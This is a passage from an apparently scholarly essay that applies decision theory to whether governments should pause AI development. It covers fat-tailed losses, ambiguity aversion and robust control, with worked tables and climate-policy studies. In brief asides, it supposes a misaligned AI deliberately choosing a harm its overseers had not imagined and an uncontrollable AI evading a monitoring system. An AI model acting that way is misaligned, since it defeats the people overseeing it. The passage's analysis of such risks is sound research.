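The probability density of x is 1.5x^(−2.5). Multiplying it by marginal utility, x², gives 1.5x^(−0.5). The area under that curve, which is expected marginal utility, is infinite. If consumption cannot fall below D, outcomes above the floor contribute 3/√D − 3 to expected marginal utility. Consumption is at the floor with probability D^1.5, and marginal utility there is 1/D², so those outcomes add 1/√D, for a total of 4/√D − 3.

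| Consumption floor | Chance of hitting it | Expected marginal utility, γ = 2 | Share of consumption worth paying to escape the gamble, γ = 2 | The same share, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 9.6 | 58% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 37 | 64% | 84% |
| 0.01% | One in a million | 397 | 66% | 95% |
| None | – | Infinite | 67% | 100% |

Lowering the floor from 1 percent to 0.01 percent multiplies expected marginal utility by almost eleven, and a quarter of the new total comes from an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The example gives an analyst no basis for choosing a floor.

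But the fourth column hardly changes. It shows what people would pay to swap the whole gamble for a certain consumption of 1. Without a floor, expected utility is −3, the same as the utility of consuming one third for certain, so they would pay two thirds. In general, expected marginal utility is infinite when γ is at least as high as the Pareto index, but expected utility is minus infinity only when γ exceeds the index by at least one. At γ = 3 the example meets both conditions, and people would give up almost all of the certain consumption to avoid the gamble.

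### Objections and replies

One of the main objections to the theorem rests on the difference between those two conditions. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reports that several economists raised it. If the first unit of protection has infinite value, a society should buy some protection, but it should not necessarily spend everything. When a society can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, the best amount to transfer is less than all of it.

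Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that climate policy can offer such certainty, because cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely without ruling it out. In Millner's model, which combines a standard damage function with a published distribution for climate sensitivity, welfare itself is infinitely bad once γ exceeds 1.5, unless policy also makes the tail thinner. With Weitzman's steeper damage function, the threshold falls to 1.15. Similarly, a perfectly safe pause in AI development removes the risk, but a safety standard that only makes disasters less frequent may leave the shape of the tail unchanged.

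In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, who built one of the most widely used economic models of climate change, objects to the utility function. He imagines an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. With γ above 1 and no floor, the function implies that we should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. But real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them is extremely expensive.

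Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy choices. Extreme outcomes can dominate the level of welfare and still be irrelevant to a decision. For example, if no available policy can stop the very largest asteroids, they do the same harm whatever the government chooses, so it can ignore them when comparing its options.

Nordhaus estimated how fat real tails are using 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Economic disasters, in which output per person fell by at least 15 percent, had a Pareto index of about 4.2. For declines of more than 70 percent, the index was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. Nordhaus concluded that with an index of 3, γ would have to be at least 4, higher than economists normally observe, for expected marginal utility to be infinite.

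That threshold is too high by 1. Nordhaus's formula uses the exponent of the density of consumption, which is one lower than the index estimated from the data. The correct threshold is the index, so if the index is 2.4, a γ of 2.4 would be enough for extreme losses to dominate. This makes the historical evidence less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. However, that evidence comes from national disasters, and the most extreme observations are all from Liberia.

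Weitzman (2009) had answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agreed that changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution easily removes the infinity, but argued that the finite number that replaces it depends on obscure details of the change. He added that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the utility function Nordhaus was criticising, so doubts about that function also apply to the model's moderate conclusions. Weitzman advised running cost–benefit analyses with many different assumptions about extremes, respecting any conclusion that holds across them, and telling policymakers when none does.

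Pindyck found that limiting marginal utility can make a thin tail look worse than a fat one. In the model, consumption is 1/(1 + T), where T is warming in degrees, and γ is 2. Suppose marginal utility stops rising at 5°C, when consumption is one sixth of normal. Expected marginal utility is then 10.4 with the thin tail and 7.9 with the fat one, because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely. If marginal utility keeps rising until 15°C, the figures are 13 with the thin tail and 17 with the fat one. A fat tail is therefore not enough to justify a stronger policy, but the example supports Weitzman in that the location of the limit still decides which tail looks worse.

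Pindyck's other objection is that a society's budget is limited. If a society faced twelve potential catastrophes and would pay 10 percent of its income to avoid each one alone, it would need 120 percent of its income to avoid them all. So a government can't work out how much to spend on AI safety without considering pandemics and nuclear war too.

Millner shows that social welfare can be unbounded below even when every individual's utility is bounded, because the few people who are most averse to risk can dominate the sum. Suppose one person in 20 has a γ above 2, one in 400 a γ above 3, one in 8,000 a γ above 4, and so on without end. If consumption falls to a twentieth of normal, each increase of 1 in γ multiplies a person's loss by about 20 but makes such people about 20 times rarer. These effects roughly cancel, so each step adds a similar amount to the total loss, which grows without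 limit. Guaranteeing everyone a tiny amount of consumption that no disaster can take away limits each person's loss, but the sum still diverges if consumption falls slightly further. A real population is finite, so its total loss would be too, but a handful of people could largely determine it.

### Where a fat tail can enter the AI problem

Extinction fits the theorem less neatly than climate damage does because it is a single loss of fixed size with an uncertain probability, p. In the running example, the expected loss is 110 × p, which cannot exceed 110 because p cannot exceed 1. Disagreement about p doesn't change this limit, since expected utility depends only on the average forecast of p, and a distribution confined between 0 and 1 has no fat tail.

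The expected loss from extinction becomes infinite only if survival has unlimited value, the case Weitzman's theorem approaches as V rises. If an AI would either make everyone infinitely rich or kill them all, and consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the breakeven probability of extinction with γ = 2 is 1/(1 + V). That is 14 percent if V is 6, 1 percent if V is 100 and 0.1 percent if V is 1,000. (Jones's figure comparable to the 14 percent is 7.1 percent, which is lower because the economy in that model also grows without AI.) Someone who counts every future generation's welfare without discounting may want to use a very high V. If the number of future people is itself uncertain and has a fat tail, the average value of survival may depend mainly on the largest future populations anyone is willing to consider.

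Disasters that leave survivors could also make extreme losses dominate the calculation. Consumption could fall by half, by 90 percent or by 99.9 percent, and nobody knows how quickly the probability declines as the fall gets larger. But for such a disaster to be a greater loss than extinction, the survivors' lives must be worse than no life at all. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, that happens when consumption falls below one seventh of today's level. An analyst who believes that nothing is worse than extinction has already capped every loss at the loss from extinction.

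The best outcomes can dominate an average as easily as the worst. Consumption can't cause this when γ is above 1, because its utility is bounded above. When γ is below 1, the expected utility of future wealth can be infinite, because utility grows exponentially with the logarithm of wealth while the probability of extreme gains may fall only as a power of that logarithm. With log utility, where γ is exactly 1, even a few observations are enough to keep expected utility finite. But a bound on the utility of consumption does not limit the value of much longer lives or many more of them.

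Suppose that a safe AI future has a 1 percent chance of being worth 10,000 and is otherwise worth 110, as before. Its average value is 208.9. If a pause permanently gives up that chance, the breakeven probability rises from 9.1 to 52 percent, and a government should continue even if it believes the most pessimistic of the three forecasts. If the pause only delays AI and keeps the same 1 percent chance, pausing is worth 199 and the breakeven probability falls to 4.7 percent. A very large possible gain is therefore a reason to hurry only if waiting would lose it. If both options have infinite value, expected utility can't rank them.

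### Estimating losses from disasters that have not happened

An analyst would need data on AI disasters to find out how fat their tail is, but the worst ones have not happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating losses by combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting. It divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined.

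Their model is a Lévy process, a random process whose changes over separate periods of equal length are independent and follow the same distribution. Total losses combine a steady trend, small random fluctuations and occasional jumps, each representing a catastrophe. For any type of catastrophe, the expected annual loss is the average number of jumps per year multiplied by their average size. The sum of several independent Lévy processes is also a Lévy process, so analysts can study bioweapons and power-grid failures separately and add the results.

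Estimates for observed catastrophes come from real events. For imagined ones, an agency writes a detailed scenario and asks underwriters to estimate how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The agency adds their answers to its running total, publishes them and writes another scenario. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues outline an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves it in twenty New York subway cars.

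They calculate how much an analyst misses by relying on experience and casual guesswork. Suppose an imagined disaster would happen once in 200 years and cost $400 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If the analyst has only a 25 percent chance of thinking of it unprompted, the estimate is too low by $1.5 billion a year on average. Speculation can also calm people down, because the underwriters are separate from the writers and can decide that a vivid story is extremely unlikely.

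The method can't quantify catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a long list of scenarios might make analysts overconfident about what remains, and that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose a kind of harm its overseers had not considered. The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may encourage others and a power grid failure can cause many other systems to fail. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure but have not yet used it to estimate actual losses from AI.

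It is also a poor test for fat tails. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite and that the distribution has a moment-generating function, a formula that gives its average, variance and other moments. Weitzman defines a fat tail as one for which that function is infinite, so their assumption excludes fat tails in his sense. Their proofs use only the average and the variance, so it might be enough to assume that both are finite. But that would still exclude Pareto distributions with an index of 2 or less, which have infinite variance and, if the index is 1 or less, an infinite average too.

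Even when a limit keeps the average finite, the average can be extremely sensitive to the index. Suppose every AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people, and death tolls follow a Pareto distribution up to the world's population of about 8 billion. The expected toll is 3,000 with an index of 1.5, about 17,000 with an index of 1 and 5.7 million with an index of 0.5. In the last case, half of the expected deaths come from the chance that everybody dies. Estimates from a few underwriters for medium-sized disasters could not reliably establish which index is correct.

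The framework also assumes risk neutrality, so it treats a $1 trillion loss as exactly a thousand times as bad as a $1 billion loss. Its estimates are useful for disasters that insurers and governments would survive. An analyst still has to convert losses into utility and choose a floor before deciding whether extreme losses should determine policy.

### Varying the bound, the tail and the value of survival

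Nordhaus suggests a practical test, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. An analyst calculates how far from the fault people should build if they plan for earthquakes that happen once a century, then repeats the calculation for earthquakes that happen once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the tail may matter, but the analyst can still find a best distance. If it keeps growing, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this case "strong tail dominance".

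A government can do the same for AI by varying the bound on losses and the tail index together. The calculation starts from the 5 percent forecast, under which continuing was worth 104.5 and pausing 100. It adds a 2 percent chance that continuing causes a lasting disaster with survivors, whose consumption is 1/x as in the earlier example. It compares their welfare with extinction using Jones's function for γ = 2, scaled so that life today is worth 100. On this scale, a safe AI future worth 110 is one in which people consume two and a half times as much as today. The table shows the value of continuing.

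| Pareto index | Floor at 14%: nothing is worse than extinction | Floor at 1% | Floor at 0.01% | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 103.9 | 103.7 | 103.6 | 103.6 |
| 1 | 103.7 | 102.8 | 101.2 | Infinitely bad |
| 0.5 | 103.2 | 98.3 | 38.3 | Infinitely bad |

If the index is 1.5, the choice of floor makes almost no difference and the government should continue. It should also continue at every index in the table if nothing can be worse than extinction. But if some outcomes can be much worse than extinction, and the index may be as low as 0.5, the government should pause. An analyst who got this result should spend less time refining the 5 percent forecast and more time studying whether such outcomes are possible and how quickly their probability falls as they become more severe.

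To test the value of survival separately, the analyst can add a bonus K to every outcome in which humanity survives, representing future generations or anything else the original values left out. The breakeven probability becomes 10/(110 + K). It falls below the equal-weighted average forecast of 8.7 percent when K exceeds about 5.4, below the 5 percent forecast when K exceeds 90, and below the 1 percent forecast when K exceeds 890. At that point even the most optimistic forecaster should favour a pause, provided that the pause is as safe as the example assumes. If K could plausibly be either 0 or 100, the analyst should give the government both recommendations and explain that the choice depends on how much the government values the survival of humanity beyond the welfare of people alive today.

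## Marking an option down when credible models disagree

Under expected utility with equal weights, continuing beats pausing by 100.5 to 100, however widely the forecasts spread around their average. Smooth ambiguity aversion, by contrast, is a decision rule that marks an option down when credible models disagree about its value, and the markdown grows with the disagreement.

### Ellsberg's urn

The rule grew out of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player first chooses between winning $10 if a red ball comes out and winning $10 if a black one does. The player then chooses between winning $10 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $10 if it is black or yellow.

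Many people pick red the first time and "black or yellow" the second. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely than black, but preferring "black or yellow" implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both of the second pair of bets. Both times, these people pick the bet with known odds, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

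These choices violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, when two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Here, making yellow a winning color in both bets reverses the choice.

### How the rule works

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a formula that permits Ellsberg's choices. It has three steps:

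1. Calculate the option's expected utility under each credible model.
2. Put each result through a function φ that always rises but gets flatter as it does so. A shortfall then counts for more than an equal gain.
3. Average the results, using the weight that the decision maker gives each model.

Suppose the player thinks the urn is equally likely to contain no black balls or 60. A bet on red has a one-in-three chance of winning under both models, while a bet on black has no chance under one and a two-in-three chance under the other. The average chance is the same, but φ penalises the spread, so the player prefers red. For the same reason, the player prefers "black or yellow" in the second choice.

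The formula separates beliefs from tastes. The weights describe the decision maker's beliefs about the models, the utility function describes attitudes to known risks, and φ describes attitudes to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility. Klibanoff and colleagues justify a curved φ with the example of a manager consulting several experts. The manager may guess that one has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed, but that guess is much shakier than a 20 percent chance in a lottery, so the manager may want to treat it more cautiously.

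A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a higher a means stronger ambiguity aversion. With this function, adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes the decision. As a grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by its expected utility under the model least favourable to it.

### Pausing overtakes continuing

In the three-forecast example, continuing is worth 108.9, 104.5 or 88, depending on which forecast is right. To express the rule's verdict in the original units, one can find the guaranteed utility that would be as good as continuing:

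value = −(1/a) × ln(average of exp(−a × expected utility)).

Pausing is worth 100 under every forecast, so it suffers no markdown.

| Aversion coefficient, a | Value of continuing (pausing = 100) | Effective weight on the 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 100.5 | 33% |
| 0.0113 | 100.0 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 98.3 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 96.2 | 76% |
| 1 | 89.1 | Over 99% |

A coefficient of only about 0.011 is enough to make pausing the better option. The last column shows the weight that a government already continuing would give each forecast when valuing a small change in policy. Ambiguity aversion works much like pessimism because it shifts weight towards the models under which the government's current choice does badly.

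When a is small, the markdown is about a/2 times the variance of the three values, so the result depends heavily on how much the forecasters disagree. Suppose they move halfway towards their average and say 4.8, 6.8 and 14.3 percent. The variance falls by three quarters, and pausing wins only if a exceeds about 0.045. If they instead say 0.5, 1.5 and 24 percent, which have the same average, an a of 0.0064 is enough. But if every forecast is below the 9.1 percent breakeven, no amount of ambiguity aversion makes pausing the better option.

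The result also depends on what counts as one model. An analyst might decide that the 5 and 20 percent forecasters share a theory and differ only about an ordinary risk within it. Merging them into a single forecast of 12.5 percent, with two thirds of the weight, leaves the overall average and each option's expected utility unchanged, but it raises the coefficient at which pausing wins from 0.011 to 0.027.

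### How much it changes climate policy

Millner, Dietz and Heal estimated the size of this effect in *Ambiguity and climate policy*. They took 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, weighted them equally, and ran them through DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. They then compared two fixed plans for cutting emissions with business as usual, and expressed the benefit of each plan as a percentage of consumption per person.

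With DICE's standard damages, ambiguity aversion made little difference. A plan to hold carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level was worth 0.63 percent of consumption to a planner who was neutral towards ambiguity and 0.76 percent to an extremely averse one. For a stricter plan, the benefit rose from 0.09 to 0.25 percent. (These figures use γ = 2 and assume that the disagreement between models never resolves.)

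Millner and colleagues then switched to a damage function from Weitzman, under which 5°C of warming reduces output by 25 percent instead of 6.5 percent. The two functions agree at 2.5°C. With the steeper one, even moderate ambiguity aversion greatly increased the value of cutting emissions, except when γ was close to 1. The 20 distributions were the same in both cases, but the steeper function increased the losses if the pessimistic ones were right. This is a reason to expect ambiguity aversion to have larger effects where the models disagree about extinction.

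Jensen and Traeger (2022) reached a much more reassuring result in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*. Their planner observes the temperature every year, updates the estimate of climate sensitivity and adjusts emissions. Moving from no ambiguity aversion to a very high level raised the social cost of carbon (the harm from one more tonne of emissions) by less than $4. They argue that studies of fixed plans find larger effects because nobody in them reacts to bad news. But the premium in their own model reached almost 150 percent far from the best path, with a lot of carbon in the air and great uncertainty about its effects. They did not analyse fat tails.

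Whether warnings arrive in time determines which of these results applies better to AI. A government that could see danger growing and stop would resemble Jensen and Traeger's planner. If the first clear evidence were the catastrophe itself, nobody could adjust afterwards, and the fixed plans would be the closer analogy.

Climate tipping points are abrupt and irreversible, so they resemble an AI catastrophe more than gradual warming does. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) found that the possibility of tipping raises the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent. Aversion to ambiguity about where the threshold lies could in principle raise or lower the tax, but *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) found that it raised the tax only slightly. Ordinary risk can matter far more. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated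 Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a study in which five interacting tipping points increased the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold without any ambiguity aversion. Leaving a catastrophe out of the model would therefore be a much bigger mistake than getting the coefficient of ambiguity aversion slightly wrong.

Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty*. They allowed for doubt about green innovation as well as the climate and its damages, and found that model uncertainty substantially changed the best investments. Their planner also worries that the models themselves are wrong, so the result does not show the effect of smooth ambiguity aversion alone.

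### When ambiguity aversion reduces precaution

It is tempting to treat ambiguity aversion as a mathematical version of the precautionary principle. But the rule rewards whatever brings the models' verdicts closer together, and protective measures don't always do that. Millner and colleagues proved that if cutting emissions always narrows the gaps between the models' expected utilities, a more ambiguity-averse planner will cut more. If it always widens them, the planner will cut less. (Both results assume that each extra cut brings a smaller net benefit than the last.)

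Suppose pausing is politically impossible and the government can buy one of two safeguards. Each would reduce the probability of catastrophe by four percentage points, but only under one of the three forecasts.

| Safeguard | Most worth paying under expected utility | Most worth paying if a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts 20% to 16%, no effect under the other forecasts | 1.47 | 2.34 |
| Cuts 5% to 1%, no effect under the other forecasts | 1.47 | 0.99 |

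The second safeguard might be a monitoring system that catches mistakes by a fairly controllable AI but that an uncontrollable one would evade. In the worst case, it only adds to the cost. An ambiguity-averse government will therefore pay a third less for it than one that maximises expected utility, and would not buy it at a price of 1.2 points.

A climate study by Liu, Wang and Zhang, which KeAi, its publisher, summarises in *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), found the same split. Without ambiguity, the best policy cut emissions by 51.5 percent. Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity raised the cut to 56.9 percent, and aversion to ambiguity about damages raised it to 54.1 percent. But aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions lowered it to 48.8 percent.

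Insurance economists distinguish self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. Bunkers and food reserves are self-insurance against an AI disaster, and safety research is mostly self-protection. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, derived conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases self-insurance but reduces self-protection. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, replied that if people make the effort one period before the uncertainty resolves, ambiguity aversion increases both under plausible conditions. Berger's timing seems more natural for AI, because safety research has to come before the danger, but it doesn't make ambiguity aversion favor a safeguard that fails in the worst case.

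Treich's earlier paper, *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), finds that ambiguity aversion raises what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death if an extra dollar is worth more to someone who lives than to someone who dies. Ambiguity aversion acts like a higher perceived risk of death, which gives people less reason to save their money. Treich judged that the effect would usually be modest. The 2010 version adds that ambiguity aversion lowers the perceived cost of protective effort but may well lower its perceived benefit too, so the overall effect on effort is unclear.

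Pausing does well in the three-forecast example because it is worth 100 under every model. If the models disagreed about the dangers of a pause, the rule would mark pausing down too.

### Choosing the coefficient

Whether a coefficient of 0.011 is small depends on the units used to measure value. If every value were ten times larger, so that safe AI was worth 1,100 instead of 110, the same preferences would require a coefficient of 0.0011.

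The size of a is easier to judge from a concrete trade. Suppose two equally credible models value an option at 90 and 110, for an average of 100. A planner with a = 0.0113 would accept a guaranteed 99.4 in place of the option, giving up just over half a point to avoid the disagreement. Anyone who would give up more than that should prefer pausing in the three-forecast example.

Millner and colleagues took their coefficient of relative ambiguity aversion, ξ, from other economists' work. It measures aversion in proportion to the level of utility. One calibration used experiments in which people gave up about 10 percent of a lottery's expected value to avoid not knowing its odds, which implied a ξ between 5 and 10 when γ = 2. Another, based on returns to financial assets, gave 8.9. Millner and colleagues used 10 as their main case but warned that the calibration depends on how one normalises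 utility.

That warning is serious for extinction. If extinction scores 0, pausing wins in the three-forecast example once ξ exceeds about 1.1, so a ξ of 5 or 10 would favor pausing. Adding 1,000 to every outcome, so that extinction scores 1,000 and pausing 1,100, doesn't change the advice from expected utility, but it raises the threshold for ξ to about 12.5. A planner with a ξ of 10 would then continue. An analyst who takes ξ from a study of lotteries therefore also has to decide where to put zero on the utility scale.

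There are other reasons to doubt that choices over urns can guide a planner facing extinction. People in these experiments risk small sums of their own money, whereas a government risks other people's lives. Someone can also open an urn and count the balls. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (2022), Denti and Pomatto give a foundation for smooth ambiguity aversion and study the special case in which the decision maker believes that data could eventually reveal the right model. Repeated draws from an urn would do that, but extinction can happen only once, so its frequency can't show whether the risk was 5 or 20 percent. Although the experiments are good evidence that many people dislike ambiguity, they are poor evidence of how much a government should sacrifice to avoid it. It seems better to report the coefficient at which the decision changes, illustrate it with a trade like the one above,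 and let elected officials say whether their own coefficient is higher or lower.

### Caution or bias?

Strict followers of Savage regard Ellsberg's choices as mistakes and would use the average forecast. The example of the two safeguards gives this objection some force. With a = 0.05, the government would choose a safeguard that cut the risk from 20 to 16 percent over an equally priced one that eliminated the risk under the 5 percent forecast, even though the first prevents less expected loss of life by the government's own weights.

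Defenders reply that the weights are not good enough to rely on that heavily. Millner and colleagues note that people often stick to Ellsberg's choices after someone points out the inconsistency. In the Allais paradox, another puzzle for expected utility but one where the odds are known, people often change their minds once they hear the explanation. Savage also cautioned that the theory suited "small worlds", in which a person can think through every contingency in advance, and the future of AI is hardly a small world. Klibanoff and colleagues call the normative case for breaking the sure-thing principle debatable, and claim only that many people would, on reflection, find it justified.

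That people remain ambiguity averse after reflection shows that the attitude isn't mere inattention, but they can still be wrong. The better argument for the rule is that it lets a government act on its doubts about the weights while still using the weights. But the rule needs precise weights for the models. Millner and colleagues admit that this makes them uneasy, because a planner who can't defend one probability of catastrophe may be no better able to defend one set of weights. Adding a layer of uncertainty about the weights doesn't solve the problem, because that layer needs precise weights too.

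The rule also responds only to disagreement among the models on the list. If all three forecasters had said 5 percent, the rule would apply no markdown, however wrong they were.

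## Guarding against a wrong model with robust control

Three forecasters who agree on a probability of 5 percent may all be relying on the same faulty model. Robust control lets a planner guard against this. Engineers developed it for controlling machines they could describe only roughly, and Hansen and Sargent adapted it to economics. The planner keeps one baseline model but also guards against models close to it, without specifying them. Hansen and Sargent argue that there are too many such models for anyone to put a proper prior on them, so the planner can't average over them.

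### An opponent who pays for distortions

The planner imagines an opponent who changes the baseline probabilities to make each option look as bad as possible. An unrestrained opponent would put all the probability on the worst outcome, so the planner penalizes every departure from the baseline. The penalty is a parameter, θ, multiplied by the relative entropy of the distorted probabilities with respect to the baseline.

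Suppose the baseline gives outcome i a probability pᵢ and the opponent changes it to qᵢ. Relative entropy is

R = Σ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

R is the logarithm of how many times likelier the opponent has made each outcome, averaged using the opponent's probabilities. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. It also measures how quickly data would distinguish the models, because if the opponent's model were true, each independent observation would add R, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in that model's favour.

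If outcome i has utility Vᵢ, the planner scores an option by the lowest value the opponent can achieve for

Σ qᵢVᵢ + θR.

The opponent does best by multiplying each baseline probability by exp(−Vᵢ/θ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Bad outcomes therefore gain probability at the expense of good ones, a pattern that Hansen and Sargent, borrowing a phrase, call a statistical version of Murphy's law. Substituting these probabilities back into the score gives a closed form:

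value = −θ × ln E[exp(−V/θ)],

where E is the average under the baseline. Economists call this rule multiplier preferences. A high θ makes distortion expensive, and as θ grows without limit the rule becomes expected utility. A low θ expresses deep distrust of the baseline.

Multiplier preferences use the same formula as smooth ambiguity aversion, with θ in place of 1/a. They apply it directly to outcomes, whereas the smooth rule applied it to the expected utility under each forecast. The opponent can therefore raise the probability of catastrophe above 5 percent even when every forecaster agrees on 5 percent.

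### A 5 percent baseline

In the running example, continuing yields 110 with 95 percent probability and 0 with 5 percent probability. Pausing always yields 100, which the opponent cannot reduce because there is only one outcome.

| Penalty, θ | Distorted probability of catastrophe | Expected utility at that probability | Penalty added back | Value of continuing (pausing = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
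| Infinite (expected utility) | 5% | 104.5 | 0 | 104.5 |
| 500 | 6.2% | 103.2 | 0.7 | 103.9 |
| 200 | 8.4% | 100.8 | 2.0 | 102.8 |
| 93 | 14.7% | 93.8 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| 40 | 45.2% | 60.3 | 27.7 | 88.0 |

The planner is indifferent when θ is about 93, and the distorted probability of catastrophe is then 14.7 percent. This is higher than the 9.1 percent above which expected utility favours pausing, because the planner also takes the penalty into account. At 14.7 percent, continuing has an expected utility of only 93.8, but the planner adds back the opponent's penalty of 6.2 for moving the probability that far. A bad scenario that requires a large departure from the baseline therefore counts for less than it would on expected utility alone.

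The 14.7 percent is not a forecast either, as Hansen (2026) warns in *Beyond Risk*, a set of slides, that such worst-case probabilities are not meant to be the policymaker's beliefs. Changing the baseline shows why. With a baseline of 1 percent, the planner doesn't become indifferent until θ falls to about 30, where the distorted probability is 29 percent. With a baseline of 8.7 percent, the average of the three forecasts, the planner becomes indifferent at a θ of about 1,060, where the distorted probability is 9.5 percent. So the planner with the most optimistic baseline has the most pessimistic distortion at the point of indifference. The distorted probabilities show only how far the baseline must be wrong before doubt changes the decision.

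They also allow a check on plausibility. Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, follow the statistician I. J. Good's advice to ask whether the worst-case model is credible. A distorted probability of 14.7 percent is lower than the most pessimistic of the three forecasts, so a planner with a 5 percent baseline could reasonably worry about it. The 29 percent needed to change the mind of a planner with a 1 percent baseline is higher than all three forecasts.

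### A penalty or a fixed limit

The planner could instead let the opponent use a fixed amount of relative entropy without penalty. In the example, a limit of 0.014 lets the opponent raise the probability from 5 percent to 9.1 percent, where the planner is indifferent between continuing and pausing. The worst case equals the breakeven probability here because no entropy penalty is added back to the planner's value. The distortion to 14.7 percent requires relative entropy of 0.067. A planner who set the limit there would value continuing at 93.8 rather than 100 and would firmly prefer to pause.

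The two versions also respond differently to the size of the loss. If extinction had a utility of −110 instead of 0, an opponent facing a penalty of 93 would gain more from each extra point of probability and would push the chance of catastrophe to 36 percent. With a fixed limit of 0.067, the chance would stay at 14.7 percent. A planner who thinks mistakes matter more when the stakes are higher should prefer the penalty, but one who uses the limit to define which probabilities are credible should prefer the limit, because credibility doesn't depend on how bad extinction is.

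Hansen and Sargent also use a penalty because it keeps plans consistent over time. Under a fixed overall limit, a plan that looked best at the start may no longer look best halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Enlarging the set of models can restore consistency, but Hansen and Sargent show that this essentially forces the planner to consider every alternative probability. A penalty applied as events unfold avoids both problems.

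With a single baseline, however, the penalty version recommends exactly what expected utility would recommend if the planner replaced V with −exp(−V/θ). A follower of Savage could therefore make all the same choices by being more averse to ordinary risk. The opponent adds something only when the planner's doubts differ by source.

A planner may fully trust the odds of a random audit but hardly trust a forecast of catastrophe. Robust control can represent this by letting the opponent distort the forecast but not the audit odds. A single attitude to risk can't reproduce this difference in trust.

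### Doubt in a full climate model

*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) uses the method in this selective way. The planner in the model chooses how much carbon to emit and how to divide output among consumption, ordinary investment and research into clean technology. Two sudden events can occur. One is the discovery of a technology that ends the need for dirty energy, which becomes more likely as research accumulates. The other reveals which of twenty damage curves is correct. It can happen only once warming passes 1.5°C, and it must happen before warming reaches 2.5°C.

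The opponent can distort the productivity of capital, the response of temperature to emissions (for which the planner has 144 models), the damage curves and the timing of the discovery. Barnett and colleagues write the penalty as ξ and compare three settings.

| | No distortion | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, share of output | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |
| Emissions, billion tonnes of carbon a year | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
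| Distorted chance that the discovery comes first | 60% | 47% | 22% |

Doubt raises research spending more than fivefold but cuts emissions by only 9 percent. Most of the increase in spending comes from doubt about the technology. When the opponent can distort only the technology, research spending still reaches 2.23 percent of output at ξ = 0.05. Doubt about the temperature response alone barely changes it, and doubt about productivity alone lowers it slightly, to 0.58 percent.

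A planner who is more pessimistic about a discovery can still spend more on looking for it. Barnett and colleagues attribute this to two opposing forces, which are easiest to see in a simpler version where the discovery is the only sudden event. The opponent makes research less attractive by delaying success, moving the median date from 33 years away to 43 at ξ = 0.1 and 66 at ξ = 0.05. But a discovery also removes a major source of uncertainty, so it is worth more to a planner who has a greater fear of a wrong model. As ξ falls, the second force is stronger at first, and research rises from 0.75 percent of output to 2.83 percent at ξ = 0.05. By ξ = 0.007 it has fallen to 1.55 percent, because success now seems so remote.

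The planner also holds back some of the response until the damage news arrives. At ξ = 0.05, research spending in the middle 80 percent of simulations is between 4.9 and 6.8 percent of output just before the news, and between 0.4 and 9.5 percent just after, depending on whether the news is good or bad.

Barnett and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of how doubt works, not as estimates, and the model is too simple to support more than that. The result about research is still useful for AI, where a safety breakthrough could play the role of clean technology. Doubting that safety research will succeed is not by itself a reason to fund less of it. The analogy fails if the research also makes AI systems more capable, because it would then bring forward both the danger and the remedy.

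### Choosing the pace of AI

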